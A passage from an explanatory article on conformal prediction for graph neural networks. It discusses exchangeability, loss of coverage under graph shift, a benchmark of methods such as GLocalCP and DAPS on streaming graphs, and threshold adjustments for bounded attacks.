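| A | genetics | genetics | astronomy | astronomy |
| B | genetics | genetics | astronomy | genetics |
| C | genetics | genetics | astronomy | genetics |
| D | genetics | both | both | both |
| E | astronomy | astronomy | astronomy | astronomy |
| F | astronomy | astronomy | astronomy | astronomy |
| Sets with the true topic | | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
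| Mean set size | | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Before the faults, the method improves on the incorrect single prediction for D. The damage to B then halves the number of correct sets but leaves every set the same size. An editor who checks only papers with two topics in their sets would check D in all three cases and miss the new errors.

### When the guarantee holds on a graph

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration nodes and the new node are equally likely to occur in any order. With nine calibration papers and one new one, the new paper's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, in which case the set contains the true topic. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, since a poor model only produces larger sets.

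Exchangeability can hold even though linked papers are not independent. Suppose the graph is fixed and the calibration nodes are a random sample of the nodes without training labels. The GNN computes every node's output from the same features and links, whichever nodes are in the sample, so swapping a calibration paper with a test paper changes no score. *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* (2023) proposed CF-GNN, which uses this property. *Graph-Localized Coverage for Conformal Prediction on Inductive Graphs* (Xu, Lu and Giannakis, 2026) explains that the 2023 paper gives conditions under which the guarantee holds on graphs, and that CF-GNN trains a correction to the GNN's outputs that makes the sets smaller.

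Three kinds of change break this argument:

- Feature noise that affects only the new nodes raises their scores but not the calibration scores.
- New nodes alter the averages of the nodes they link to, so scores from before and after their arrival are not comparable.
- Rewiring has the same effect if the calibration scores come from the old graph.

The damage can be repaired if the shift affects the calibration nodes in the same way and their labels remain correct. Rerunning the model on the changed graph gives those nodes new scores, from which a new threshold can be computed. The next table applies both options to the solvable model at a target coverage of 95%, using the Gaussian distributions in Bahi's theory.

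| Graph | Old threshold: coverage, set size | New threshold: coverage, set size |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95%, 1.04 | 95%, 1.04 |
| Half the edges rewired | 80%, 1.10 | 95%, 1.56 |
| Noise variance five times the original | 81%, 1.05 | 95%, 1.47 |

With the old threshold, the sets stay almost as small as before the shift but miss the true topic about four times as often. Recalculating the threshold restores coverage because the sets then list both topics for about half the papers. The larger sets also show that the model has become less useful, which was not apparent from the old ones.

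Even on an unchanged graph, the guarantee holds only on average over all nodes. A method can reach 90% coverage overall by covering 98% of well-connected papers and a much smaller share of isolated ones.

### Coverage when nodes keep arriving

Xu and colleagues tested several methods on seven graphs where nodes arrive one at a time. They trained a GNN on about 10% of the nodes, froze it, and used the next 200 nodes for calibration. The target coverage was 0.90.

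DAPS and SNAPS were designed mainly for fixed graphs. DAPS, which Zargarbashi, Antonelli and Bojchevski introduced in 2023, spreads the scores over neighbours, on the assumption that linked nodes are alike. SNAPS, from 2024, also uses nodes with similar features. NAPS-U accepts new nodes and gives more weight to calibration nodes that are close to them in the graph. The table gives coverage, then mean set size.

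| Graph (number of classes) | NAPS-U | DAPS | SNAPS | GLocalCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteSeer (6) | 1.00, 5.98 | 0.73, 2.15 | 0.77, 2.03 | 0.90, 2.97 |
| PubMed (3) | 1.00, 3.00 | 0.83, 1.03 | 0.85, 1.04 | 0.90, 1.16 |
| Amazon Computers (10) | 0.97, 6.00 | 0.87, 1.54 | 0.88, 1.54 | 0.90, 1.47 |
| Roman Empire (18) | 1.00, 18.00 | 0.76, 5.40 | 0.76, 4.90 | 0.90, 5.36 |
| OGBN Arxiv (40) | 1.00, 40.00 | 0.87, 6.22 | 0.86, 6.09 | 0.90, 10.56 |

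DAPS and SNAPS fell short of the coverage target on all seven graphs. On six of them, including CiteSeer and Roman Empire, the nodes arrived in random order, so a drift towards new kinds of node cannot explain the shortfall. The graph's growth alone may explain it, since growth keeps changing the neighbourhoods that the scores depend on. NAPS-U met the target mostly by including nearly every class in its prediction sets, perhaps because few of the 200 calibration nodes were close to a given new node.

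GLocalCP, the method of Xu and colleagues, adjusts its threshold after every prediction. At a target of 90%, it raises the threshold by nine small steps when the prediction set misses the true label and lowers it by one step when the set contains the label. The threshold can stay stable only if there are nine hits for each miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90% however the graph changes, without assuming exchangeability.

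It also applies part of each adjustment only to nodes with similar GNN representations, so that excess coverage in one region doesn't offset errors in another. On Amazon Computers, this reduced the largest local deviation from target coverage from 6.2 percentage points to 1.4. Finally, it makes prediction sets larger for nodes whose predictions vary between dropout runs and smaller for other nodes, which cut the mean set size on OGBN Arxiv from 13.9 to 10.6.

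The comparison favours GLocalCP because it receives the true label after every prediction and the other methods do not. A traffic forecaster gets such feedback within minutes, but an editor or a fraud team learns the true label only for cases that somebody checks. The guarantee also applies to an average over time, so after a sudden fault, many sets can miss the true label before the threshold adjusts.

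The same study tested methods that predict whether a link exists. Two from 2025, RR-CQR and RR-Mondrian, had coverage of 0.87 to 0.94 on the seven graphs. Their prediction sets averaged 1.36 to 1.86 labels out of a possible 2, so many sets contained both "link" and "no link" and were uninformative.

Without new labels, conformal prediction has the same problem as STAC. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalculate the threshold using the model's own predictions as labels, and replace some of them with random labels where the model is uncertain. On images, this recovered part of the lost coverage but made the sets larger. They also prove lower bounds on coverage, which depend on the classifier's original loss and on how far the features of each class have moved. The proofs assume that this movement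 is bounded. On a graph, the recalculation would treat a confident but wrong prediction, such as the one for B, as a correct label.

### Allowing for a limited attack

Conformal prediction can also protect against an attack or fault of limited size. The method calculates how far the damage could raise the true label's score, then raises the threshold by that amount. Any label that would have been in the set before the damage stays in it, so coverage cannot fall below the target.

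In the six-paper example, the fault in B's file changes the difference between its two word counts by 12. B's and C's averages each cover three papers, so their logit gaps move by 4, and A's moves by 3. To tolerate changes of up to 4, a set has to include every topic with a probability of at least 1.2%, rather than at least 40%. All six papers then get both topics, with or without the fault, so coverage is 100% but the editor has to check every paper.

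The same fault has less effect in a denser graph. If every paper had 40 neighbours, it would move each gap by only 0.29, and the required probability would fall from 40% to 33%. An attacker who can rewire many of a paper's links would raise the required probability again, because the averages could then change almost completely. For a trained GNN, the largest possible change is much harder to calculate. One approach is to average the GNN's predictions over many randomly perturbed copies of the graph, which limits how much any small set of changes can alter the result.
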